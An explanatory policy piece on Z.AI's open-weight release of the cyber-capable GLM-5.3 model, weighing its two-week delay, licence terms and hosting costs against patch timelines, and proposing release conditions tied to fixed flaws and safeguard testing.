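Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights, although no American law required it to. The company wrote on its model page that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", although Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

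Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, two weeks after announcing the model, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement covers the biggest cloud companies but not the small hosts that an attacker would be more likely to choose.

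The page also lists the model's size as 753 billion parameters, more than twice the 320 billion given in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If the larger figure is right, a copy compressed as much as K3 would need about four rented chips instead of two. The four would cost roughly $20 an hour, which is still cheap for a criminal group.

The delay gave selected security partners some time with the model before attackers had it. Z.AI said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But two weeks is very little time to repair software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives those companies 90 days to issue a fix before it publishes the details. Many users then take weeks more to install the fix.

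Z.AI's restrictions, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetting of users, ended when it released the weights. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model afterwards.

A stricter staged release would depend on conditions instead of a date. The developer could wait until maintainers had fixed the serious flaws found during the trial, or until outside testers had tried to remove the safeguards and measured the result. The developer would also need to say in advance which results would make it keep the weights private, as in the red lines Tse and colleagues propose.

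Customers who only want a cheap model would lose little from a longer wait, because the developer could sell them access in the meantime. The wait would be harder on a hospital that has to keep patients' records on its own machines, or a security team that cannot send its logs to an outside company. Both could keep using an older open model until the new one was released.
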